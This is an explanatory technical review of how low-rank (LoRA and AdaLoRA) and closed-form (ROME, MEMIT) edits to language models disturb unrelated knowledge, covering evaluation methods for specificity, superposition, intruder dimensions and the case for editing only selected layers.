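# Side effects of low-rank model edits on unrelated knowledge, and editing only selected layers

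## What a low-rank edit is and how its side effects are measured

Model editing means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer on one matter, called the target, and keeps its old answers on everything else. The target may be a fact, such as who holds a certain post, or the right function to call in a piece of code. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is one of the editing methods that needs relatively little compute. It leaves the model's existing weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. It is often easy to get the new answer this way, but the correction also tends to change answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have proposed limiting this damage by confining the correction to selected layers of the model. Whether that works depends partly on how one measures the damage, and the common measurements give very different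 results.

### Layers, and why anyone edits them

The models at issue are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that works on each token by itself. Both parts add their output to a running total. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step through one layer as

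h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's representation after layer l, a(l) is what the attention part adds, and m(l) is what the feed-forward part adds. The model computes its next-token prediction from the last h, which is the starting vector plus the contributions of every layer, so several layers can each supply part of one fact. Each layer computes its contribution from the total so far, so changing the weights of layer 5 alters the input to every later layer and can disturb what those layers compute, even though their own weights are unchanged.

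In the standard design, the attention part has four weight matrices (the query, key, value and output projections) and the feed-forward part has two. An edit changes one or more of these matrices, in one or more layers.

The main reason to edit a model is to avoid retraining it when facts change after its training data was collected. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, argue that retraining a whole model whenever a programming library retires a function costs far too much, while an edit with a variant of LoRA took them about five seconds on models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning also takes less computing than retraining, but Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, distinguish it from editing. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task with a dataset for that task, while editing updates particular facts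 with little data and little computing. LoRA was developed for fine-tuning and later adopted for editing. Lin and colleagues attribute some of its poor editing results to its design, which aimed at efficient adaptation rather than precise changes to single facts.

### LoRA and AdaLoRA

Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA keeps W frozen and replaces it in the computation by

W′ = W + γBA

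where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a scaling constant. The number r is the rank, and it is small; Lin and colleagues use 8. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who introduced the method, fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero at the outset, and training starts from exactly the original model. They set γ to α/r, with α a constant, so that someone who changes the rank has less need to tune the other settings again. Training adjusts only A and B, by gradient descent, to raise the probability of the wanted text. Afterwards one can multiply the two matrices out and add the result into W, and the edited model runs as fast as the original did.

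A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs to learn a new task is inherently low-rank. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288.

The rank of an update limits how many independent directions it can use, but not how large it is or how many weights it changes. The product BA is itself a 4096 × 4096 matrix, normally with no zeros in it, so training 65,536 numbers normally changes all 16.8 million original weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism of LoRA as an editing tool in *RoseLoRA*. The training objective doesn't protect the model's other answers either, because it includes only the probability of the training text, which for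 an edit may be a single sentence.

Plain LoRA also gives every matrix the same rank, wherever in the model it sits. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, had reason to think this wasteful. They fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTaV3-base, on a language-understanding task with a fixed budget of 280,000 trainable numbers and varied only where the numbers went. Feed-forward matrices repaid the investment better than attention matrices, and the top layers better than the bottom ones. Their method, AdaLoRA, therefore moves rank around during training. It writes the update as

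W′ = W + PΛQ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix, and a penalty in training keeps the columns of P, and likewise the rows of Q, close to perpendicular to one another. Each number on the diagonal, together with its column of P and its row of Q, makes up one independent direction of the update. Zhang and colleagues call this a triplet. Setting the diagonal number to zero switches the triplet off and lowers the rank of that matrix by one.

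AdaLoRA decides which triplets to switch off by scoring every trainable number w by its sensitivity, |w · ∂L/∂w|, where L is the training loss. This approximates how much the loss would change if w were zero. The estimate from any one batch of data is noisy, so the method multiplies a running average of the sensitivity by a running average of how much it fluctuates. A triplet's score is the sum of its diagonal number's score, the mean score in its column and the mean score in its row. The method ranks the triplets from all the model's matrices together, keeps as many as the current budget allows, and zeroes the diagonal numbers of the rest. It keeps their columns and rows, so a triplet dropped by mistake can come back. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024), the budget usually starts at about 1.5 times its final size and shrinks along a cubic curve.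 A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), describes the outcome as a task-dependent allocation of rank across layers.

AdaLoRA already chooses among layers to some extent, but it favors changes that reduce the training loss, which here means changes that help produce the new answer. A direction in some layer may be very useful for the edit and also matter for many other answers, and AdaLoRA's score does not penalize it for that.

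Closed-form editors such as ROME and MEMIT compute their update from a formula. They treat the second feed-forward matrix of a layer as a memory that links keys (roughly, the subject of a fact) to values (what the model recalls about that subject). They then solve a least-squares problem for the change that stores the new pair while disturbing other keys as little as possible. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in their paper on locating facts, makes a single rank-one change in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several consecutive layers (layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J) and can store thousands of facts at once. The formula is thus designed to preserve old knowledge, but how well it does so depends on how well a sample of ordinary text represents the old keys.

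### One edit, four criteria

Researchers judge an edit by four criteria. An example from *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all four. A model with old training data answers the question "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" with "Ilya Sutskever". The edit should change that answer to "Jakub Pachocki".

Effectiveness is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Lin and colleagues write this as f_e(x) = y, where x is the prompt, y is the new answer and f_e is the edited model. Generalization is whether the model still answers "Pachocki" when the prompt is reworded, for example as "Who leads research at OpenAI as its chief scientist?" Huang and colleagues also count yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions as tests of generalization. Portability is whether the edit carries over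 to a different context that depends on the same fact. For example, the model's answer to where OpenAI's chief scientist was born should change from Russia to Poland. Specificity, which many papers call locality, is whether answers on unrelated matters stay the same. For example, the edit should not change the answer to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?"

Portability means slightly different things in different studies. In the birthplace question, the model has to combine the new fact with a second one, and Huang and colleagues test chains of up to six steps. Lin and colleagues, who edit code models, test portability with another real piece of code that needs the same function, which involves no chain of reasoning. Portability figures from the two settings are therefore hard to compare.

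Specificity concerns whether a model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit, not whether they are correct. Lin and colleagues require f_e(x) = f(x) for every unrelated input x, where f is the original model. If the original model named the wrong person as CEO, a perfectly specific edit to an unrelated fact leaves that mistake in place. Huang and colleagues accordingly count how many answers stay unchanged. Many other benchmarks instead count how many answers are correct, which is a different quantity and causes many problems.

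An edit can do well on one of the four scores and badly on another. Huang and colleagues collected questions that each model got wrong, so every model started from zero on effectiveness. LoRA was the most effective of the editors that change weights. Yet models did worse on some types of reworded question after a LoRA edit than before it, and nearly every editor left the model below its unedited score on questions of two steps or more. An unedited model can score above zero on these tests because it may get a fact wrong in one wording and right in another. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On an existing collection of recent Wikidata facts, Huang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for LoRA with Llama2-7B. For AdaLoRA on the same collection, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, Wang and colleagues reprint figures of 65.6% for effectiveness, 55.8% for specificity and 47.2%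 for portability. Different training settings or scoring rules could easily produce a gap of that size.

### Testing specificity

Specificity covers every unrelated input, but nobody can test them all, so any test uses a sample. The result depends heavily on which inputs are in that sample.

The simplest way to test for side effects is to draw unrelated facts at random. The question-answering dataset zsRE works this way in most editing papers, pairing each edit with one unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues showed that this test detects little of the damage. They fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to insert facts. On the random zsRE facts, the edited models scored 23.2% against 24.2% for the unedited model, a negligible loss. When they used the same method and model with their own dataset, CounterFact, which tests facts close to the target, the score fell from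 78.1% to 40.4%. Their explanation is that random facts come from an enormous space, while an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

A second reason the zsRE figure hardly moves is that the model answers few of the questions correctly even before editing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of the dataset's specificity questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model judge the replies. Only about a third agreed with the dataset's answer. A test that counts correct answers cannot show a decline on the other two thirds.

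A harder test uses near neighbours of the edited subject. CounterFact finds these by looking for other subjects that share the edit's relation and old answer. For example, one edit changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and a neighbour is Robert Millikan, also a physicist. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer. After two of the older editing methods made the edit, it described him as a medical scientist. The neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts on which the edited model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Lin and colleagues run a comparable test for code on the snippets most similar to the edited one that involve neither the old function nor the new.

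Even tests on neighbour prompts can miss damage that appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts". Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbour prompt, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

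| | Neighbour prompt alone | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The unedited model's score drops too, perhaps because models favour whatever they have just read, so the fair comparison is within each column. With the neighbour prompt alone, ROME scores 0.02 below the unedited model, which would suggest that its edits have almost no side effects. With the edited statement first, it scores 0.38 below. The ranking of the editors also changes, with MEMIT best in the left column and constrained fine-tuning best in the right. None of these edits used LoRA, so the figures are better evidence about the tests than about low-rank training, but there is no obvious reason why a LoRA edit would avoid the problem.

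The neighbourhood score has another weakness, which is that it compares just two candidate answers. Suppose an edit pushes a neighbour's answer from Paris to some third city. As long as Paris remains likelier than Rome, the prompt counts as intact. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also compare the whole distribution over next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

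where P(w) is the probability of token w in the original model, P*(w) its probability in the edited one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when nothing has changed. For ROME on GPT-2 XL it rose about twentyfold when the edited statement came first.

Liu and colleagues add an easier measure to interpret, the share of the model's k most likely next tokens that stay the same after the edit. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. The two-candidate score fell from 89.3 to 87.7, which most papers would report as almost no loss, but the most likely next token stayed the same on only 76.8% of the prompts. When they varied the strength of MEMIT's protection for old knowledge by a factor of ten thousand, the two-candidate score moved by less than three points, while agreement on the most likely token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. On zsRE, the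 usual score rose from 38.6 to 43.3 after editing, even though the most likely token changed on more than half of the questions.

Some of that change is surely not damage. If an edited model begins its reply with a different but acceptable word, it has lost nothing, yet likeliest-token agreement counts this as a difference. Liu and colleagues concede that looking at a single token position leaves out alternative valid continuations, so 76.8% agreement doesn't mean that the model has lost 23.2% of the facts. Their figures do show that the older scores barely respond to changes in how strongly an edit disturbs the model, and that they rank editing methods inconsistently. Across the two datasets, the ranking of ten editors by the older scores was close to random, whereas the ranking by likeliest-token agreement was nearly the same both times.

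### Scores that supply part of the answer

Many published scores for both specificity and effectiveness use teacher forcing. Under this procedure, the evaluator checks the model's prediction for each token of an answer after giving it the correct preceding tokens, even if the model would have produced different ones. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake carries forward. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A model given "Massachusetts" may well get the remaining words right without using the question at all. When they tested the unedited Llama model, its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it could not. Such a small difference makes the score a poor way to detect whether a model has lost knowledge.

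*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much common evaluation practices inflate the reported success of edits. Editing papers commonly report effectiveness of around 96%. When six methods were used to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, and the edited models then answered freely, the average was 38.5%. Controlled runs on Llama-3-8b changed one element of the procedure at a time. With a task instruction before the question, dropping teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 0.930 to 0.851 and one fine-tuning method's from 0.937 to 0.800. Another common practice, cutting the output at the length of the correct answer, inflated scores even more. Without an instruction, letting the model end its own output lowered the fine-tuning method's score from 1.000 to 0.202, because the edited models continued past the answer and repeated or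 contradicted it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

The conventional procedure's leniency also hides side effects. Yang and colleagues found few after a single edit. After 1,000 sequential edits with the fine-tuning method on Llama-2-7b-chat, specificity was 0.420 by the conventional procedure but 0.072 when the model generated freely. GRACE, a method that keeps its edits in a separate module and leaves the original weights alone, scored 1.000 both ways, though it changed few of the answers it was meant to change. Evaluation practice has begun to change. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats scores from free generation as a core measure and adds a test of general capabilities to the usual criteria.

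The last kind of test measures general ability, meaning performance on broad benchmarks unrelated to the edit. Yang and colleagues note that specificity tests are too narrow to show the full extent of the side effects, and that editing can seriously harm a model's performance on ordinary tasks. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracks how the neighbourhood score, the survival of earlier edits, and performance on such tasks change as edits accumulate. When MEMIT was applied to GPT-J one fact at a time, the neighbourhood score declined steadily. Some studies of LoRA instead count the factual questions a model could answer before training but can't afterwards.

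Broad benchmarks detect diffuse damage that a few neighbour prompts might miss, but they are a bad way to judge a single edit. A benchmark of general knowledge or reasoning averages over thousands of questions, perhaps none of them close to the edit's target, so an edit can spoil the model's answers to most neighbour prompts without changing the average.

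## Why a low-rank edit changes answers to unrelated questions

A LoRA edit trains few parameters but normally changes every weight in the target matrix. By contrast, *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) describes an update that changes only 1–2% of a model's weights but can have a high rank.

How many answers change depends on how the edited matrix responds to the inputs that other questions produce, so the number of changed weights alone doesn't determine it.

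### Overlap between inputs

When the model processes an unrelated question, an edited matrix receives some vector x′ and outputs Wx′ + γBAx′ instead of Wx′. The product Ax′ consists of r numbers, each measuring how far x′ points along one row of A, and B turns those numbers into a shift of the output. If x′ is perpendicular to every row of A, the output does not change, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes for image generators. At rank 8, at least 4,088 of the 4,096 independent input directions produce no shift, but almost any real input has some component along the other eight. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) adds that the shift varies with the input and can affect every coordinate of the representation.

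A rank-one update shows how large the shift is. Let x be the input that the target prompt produces, and δ the change in output that yields the new answer. The update

ΔW = δxᵀ/‖x‖²

does the job, because ΔW multiplied by x is exactly δ. For another input x′ of the same length,

ΔWx′ = δ(xᵀx′)/‖x‖² = δ cos θ

where θ is the angle between x and x′. An input with a cosine of 0.6 to the target moves by 60% of δ, and one with a cosine of 0.1 moves by 10%. With a negative cosine it moves the opposite way. The answer itself changes only if the shift lifts another token into first place. A 60% shift may well do that, while a 10% shift will mostly alter probabilities and flip an answer only where two candidates were already close.

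*ALOE* (2026), which proposes an editing method, distinguishes what an edit writes from its address, the set of internal states it acts on. In the formula above, δ is what the edit writes and xᵀ/‖x‖² is the address. The address must be broad enough to cover rewordings of the prompt but narrow enough to exclude unrelated inputs. Generalization therefore relies on the same overlap with x that harms specificity. For example, this update shifts a rewording and an unrelated question equally if both have a cosine of 0.6 to x.

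One step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single input vector x produces an update of much the same form. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is an error vector times xᵀ, so the step adds a rank-one matrix that shifts the output for another input x′ in proportion to its overlap with x. LoRA's first step is less selective. Because B begins at zero and A is random, this step changes only B, and the shift on x′ depends on the overlap between Ax and Ax′, which have only r entries each. The cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 in magnitude if they have 4,096 entries, but about 0.35 if they have eight. At rank 8, an input perpendicular to x can therefore receive about a third of the target's shift after the first step, in either direction. Later steps also train A and may reduce this shift, but the loss does not require them to.

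When an edit covers many layers, the target moves, to a first approximation, by the sum of the layers' contributions. An unrelated input moves by the same sum with each contribution multiplied by that layer's cosine. Suppose the target needs to move by δ, 32 layers each contribute δ/32, and the cosine is 0.1 in every layer. The unrelated input then moves by 0.1δ, the same as if one layer contributed all of δ, so spreading an edit across layers is not harmful in itself. But if training makes each layer contribute a full δ, the unrelated input moves by 3.2δ.

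Changes to different layers can also partly cancel on the target but cancel less on other inputs. For example, suppose one layer's change moves the target three units toward the new answer and another's moves it two units back, for a net movement of one unit. An unrelated input whose cosine similarity with the target is 0.6 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second moves by 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 units, which is more than the target moves. A training loss computed only on the target does not measure this side effect.

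These sums leave out how an edit affects later layers. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied this effect in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, using a simplified model made only of attention layers. Their analysis suggests that forgetting, the loss of what a model could do before training, sets in abruptly both as the update grows and as the network gets deeper.

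### What the training loss leaves out

Because the usual loss for a LoRA edit covers only the new answer, two updates that make that answer equally likely get the same loss, even if one of them ruins a thousand other answers. Closed-form editors include a term for what should stay the same. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write ROME's objective as

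minimize ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, Ŵ the edited one, and K₀ a collection of keys whose outputs should not change. The new fact has key kₑ and value vₑ. MEMIT replaces the strict condition with a second squared error, so that it can trade a little accuracy on the new facts for less disturbance. ROME's solution is

ΔW = (vₑ − W₀kₑ) kₑᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ), with C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

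If C₀ were the identity matrix, this would be the earlier rank-one update, with kₑ in place of x and vₑ − W₀kₑ in place of δ. In practice, C₀ measures how large the sampled keys tend to be along each direction, and its inverse reduces the edit's weight on the directions where they are large.

In a two-dimensional example, the new key is (1, 1) and the sample's keys lie mostly along the first axis, so that C₀ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Without the correction, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get 50% of the target's shift. With it, (1, 0) gets 1% and (0, 1) gets 99%. The preservation term has moved the interference onto inputs that are rare in the sample. This usually makes the total damage far smaller, but an unusual fact can be damaged more than under the plain update.

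Adding a preservation term to LoRA also reduces forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes weight changes that are estimated to harm earlier abilities. This recovered roughly four percentage points of the performance that plain LoRA lost on the model's earlier material, though stronger penalties made the model learn the new task less well or more slowly. The experiment fine-tuned the model on a whole task, so the gain may not be the same size for edits to single facts. Other methods project the update away from directions that matter for old knowledge.

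### Facts that share features

A low-rank edit to one fact would not affect other facts if each fact used a direction perpendicular to all the others. But a layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand such directions, and a language model stores far more facts than that, so some of the directions overlap. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

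Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured how much it matters for editing. They showed that, after a series of closed-form edits, the shift on an untouched fact j is

Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, with p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

where the sum runs over the edits, kᵢ is the key of edit i, δᵢ is the change it makes to its own target, and C has the same role as C₀ above. The coefficient p does the work of the cosine in the rank-one example. At zero the edit leaves fact j alone, and at one it moves fact j as much as the target.

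They computed p for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama2-13B, and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large, so a typical edit barely affects most facts but affects a few almost as much as its target. A random sample of test questions will mostly leave out those few facts. Overlap was weaker in larger models and, within a model, in earlier layers. The choice of layer can therefore change how much an edit interferes with other facts, but no layer they examined was free of interference.

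Hu, Cao and colleagues' most vivid example is the pair Vladimir Mayakovsky, the poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, the dissident. The overlap p between their keys exceeded 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and was 1.00 in GPT-J. They report that an edit making French Mayakovsky's native language also makes the model give French as Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", from rival companies, also reach 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu, Cao and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the keys probably match in GPT-J because both surnames end in "-ovsky" and both product names in ".1". These editors read the key at the last token of the subject, and GPT-J's first feed-forward part receives only the current token, because it runs alongside attention instead of after it. The keys in each pair would therefore be identical whatever the subjects had in common. If so, the pairs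 are weak evidence of shared knowledge, though the overlap in later layers needs another explanation.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on other facts about the same subject from those on seemingly unrelated facts whose internal representations in the model are close to that of the edited fact. It uses the cosine similarity between two facts' representations to predict which facts an edit will disturb.

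*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rival explanation that depends less on overlap. Its premise is that a model's internal representations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If activations along a weak direction normally vary by 0.01, an edit that shifts them by 0.05 overwhelms the original signal, but the same shift would be negligible along a strong direction. On this account, even a small change in one layer can do disproportionate harm, so restricting an edit to a few layers would not be enough to make it safe.

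### Which facts cause damage and which suffer it

Nobody knows exactly which facts a real language model stores or how they connect, so in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, drawn from 200 entities and 50 relations. One set of facts spread its links evenly over the entities, while the other gave a few entities many links and most only a few, which is closer to real knowledge. They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers until the models answered about 99% of the questions correctly, then used ROME to change single facts.

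In every model, at least 99% of facts with the edited relation but a different subject kept their original answer. Answers to questions about the edited subject changed much more often.

| Facts and model | Same-subject answers kept | Same-relation answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Even links, 6 layers | 57% | 99.96% |
| Even links, 12 layers | 40% | 99.8% |
| Even links, 24 layers | 36% | 99.1% |
| Uneven links, 6 layers | 48% | 99.9% |
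| Uneven links, 12 layers | 25% | 99.9% |
| Uneven links, 24 layers | 17% | 99.8% |

Much of this happens because ROME takes its key from the subject. In these three-token sequences, the subject comes before the relation, so the first layer, where ROME made its edit, computes the same key for every fact about that subject. At that point, the edit can't separate the subject's employer from its birthplace. A LoRA edit on a full sentence also trains on later tokens, where the relation is available, so its damage could be distributed differently.

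The size of the shift explains only part of the difference. Takahashi and colleagues measured the shift by multiplying each fact's key by the update. In the six-layer model with even links, the average was 19.2 for same-subject facts and 3.8 for same-relation facts, as the overlap account predicts. In the 24-layer model with uneven links, the averages were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, but only 17% of same-subject facts survived, compared with 99.8% of same-relation facts. The effect of a shift evidently also depends heavily on what later layers do with it.

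Edits to subjects with many links did the most damage. The rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the loss of accuracy was 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 in the three models when links were uneven, and about 0.3 when they were even. The strong correlations arise partly because a subject with more links appears in more facts, so an edit that mainly harms facts about its own subject can harm more of them. Edits that changed the subject's representation more also tended to do more damage, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.71, except in the 24-layer model with uneven links, where there was no relationship.

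Takahashi and colleagues found that, in all six models, an edit was more likely to change other facts about the same subject if their relation was similar to the edited one. Editing someone's place of birth should therefore be more likely to change the model's answer about their place of residence than about their profession. They also report that facts are more vulnerable when their objects lie in a crowded region of the representation space, but the differences were mostly tiny, and in one model they were reversed. A third measure, which they call distortion, divides the change in a fact's final representation by the change in its subject's representation. Distortion was higher for affected facts in every model, but this is nearly true by definition, since a fact's answer can't change unless its final representation does.

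The models in this experiment are tiny, every name is a single token, and ROME is the only editing method tested. The experiment is good evidence that the damage depends on the structure of what a model has learned, but weaker evidence about which facts a LoRA edit will harm in a large model.

### Intruder dimensions

Overlap determines what share of the target's shift reaches another input. The harm also depends on the update's strength, which LoRA tends to concentrate in a few directions.

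The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ. Each piece takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds that much of u to the output, so the pieces with the largest σ have the most influence. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, kept the strongest pieces almost unchanged, while LoRA often added strong new ones whose u resembled none of the original directions. The paper calls these new directions intruder dimensions and defines them as those whose cosine with every original direction stays below a chosen limit ε. Although the original directions span the whole space, a new direction can meet this condition by mixing a little of many of them.

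An intruder dimension with a large singular value σ does harm even on inputs that barely overlap with it. When the cosine between them is only 0.05, a large enough σ still shifts the layer's output substantially, in a direction that was not dominant in the original layer.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank them after training. In LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 update trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell by 0.1%, while the forgetting caused by training fell by 33.3%. In a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, a milder reduction cut forgetting by 33.2% without lowering accuracy. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come simply from making the weights smaller. AdaLoRA, which moves rank between matrices, also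 produced intruders.

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to defining intruders by their cosines. Reordering a network's hidden units, with matching changes to the neighbouring matrices, changes the cosines but leaves every output the same, so low cosines alone don't prove that a model has lost anything. This is a fair criticism of counting intruders as a general measure of forgetting. It is a weaker objection to the shrinking experiment, which changed the intruders and observed the effect on the model's predictions.

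Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, link forgetting to the size of the update's singular values, without relying on intruder dimensions. They derive an upper limit on how well the updated weights can still fit the original training data, and this limit falls as the singular values grow. The limit depends on the weight direction that affects this fit least. In large networks that effect is often close to zero, so the limit may rule out almost nothing. Their experiment is more informative. As RoBERTa-base trained on a language task, the largest singular value of the LoRA update rose and accuracy on the original material fell.

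### When an update becomes strong enough

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Multiply a trained update by a factor s, so that s = 1 is the update as trained. They predict that an intruder appears in a given weight matrix once s reaches

s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the update, γ is LoRA's scaling constant, and θ̄ is the critical strength for that matrix. If θ̄ is 6 and γσ₁(BA) is 4, then s* is 1.5, and the update could grow by 50% before an intruder appeared. If s* is below 1, the trained update is already past the threshold.

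Only the singular values of the original matrix enter into θ̄. Xie and Alanwar define

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2)

where the σᵢ are the p original singular values, c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and z₀ lies just above the largest σᵢ. A rank-one update of strength θ, pointing in a random direction, creates a new singular value z above all the old ones when D(z) = 1/θ². Because D falls as z rises, a weak update, for which 1/θ² is large, has no solution in that range and stays buried among the original singular values. The exact position of z₀ is a matter of choice, and moving it within a reasonable range typically changed θ̄ by a factor of a little over two.

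They tested the formula on 18 adapters (trained LoRA updates) across seven models. For each weight matrix, they varied s and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared, for 9,840 scans in all. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases. Guessing each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices does slightly better, at 83%, but this requires measuring the thresholds first and cannot rank the matrices. The formula ranks them moderately well, with a correlation of 0.66, and separates matrices with and without intruders at s = 1 quite accurately. Intruders tended to appear at strengths lower than predicted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

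Xie and Alanwar tested whether matrices past the threshold cause the forgetting by strengthening either those matrices alone or only the others, keeping the total size of the change equal. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. With a rank-256 adapter on Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the matrices past the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened the others. Strengthening the matrices past the threshold thus led to perplexity up to 240 times higher than strengthening the others, but the ratio was only about 1.5 on Qwen and Llama models. Perplexity also exaggerates large differences, because it is the exponential of the average loss per token. On Mistral, the loss itself rose by about 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of less than four.

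The result suggests that some matrices tolerate an edit better than others, and selecting layers depends on such differences. However, when Xie and Alanwar capped the Mistral adapter's strength separately for each matrix, the 62% drop in forgetting was about the same as with a uniform reduction of the same average size. Halving the learning rate reduced forgetting even more.

All 18 adapters were trained on mathematics problems or general instructions, over 1,000 training steps. None was an edit of a single fact, so these experiments don't show whether such an edit would cross the threshold. A short edit might stay well below it, or a high learning rate might push the edit across. The formula makes this easy to check for any given edit.

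### Low rank as a restraint

There is also good evidence that low-rank training causes less forgetting than training all the weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and tested it on common-sense and science questions. After instruction training on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on those questions and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. LoRA models with higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA update, so they could affect the model's response to other inputs along many more directions.

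LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning was smaller in mathematics, where the scores at rank 256 were 0.567 and 0.559. LoRA forgot less after training on code partly because it learned less. A rank-64 model solved 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes through the data, against 49.7% for full fine-tuning at its best. At rank 256, though, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA when both methods reached the same accuracy.

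Later results suggest that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning only under some conditions. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that LoRA forgot slightly more than full fine-tuning on one task (6.6 against 5.3) and much less on another (0.4 against 2.7). Shuttleworth and colleagues found that at high learning rates LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar's measurements suggest why. Full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 350 to 400 directions, each far too weak to cross the threshold, whereas LoRA concentrated a comparable change in at most r directions. A low rank limits how many directions an update can disturb, but it can also make the update disturb each one more strongly.

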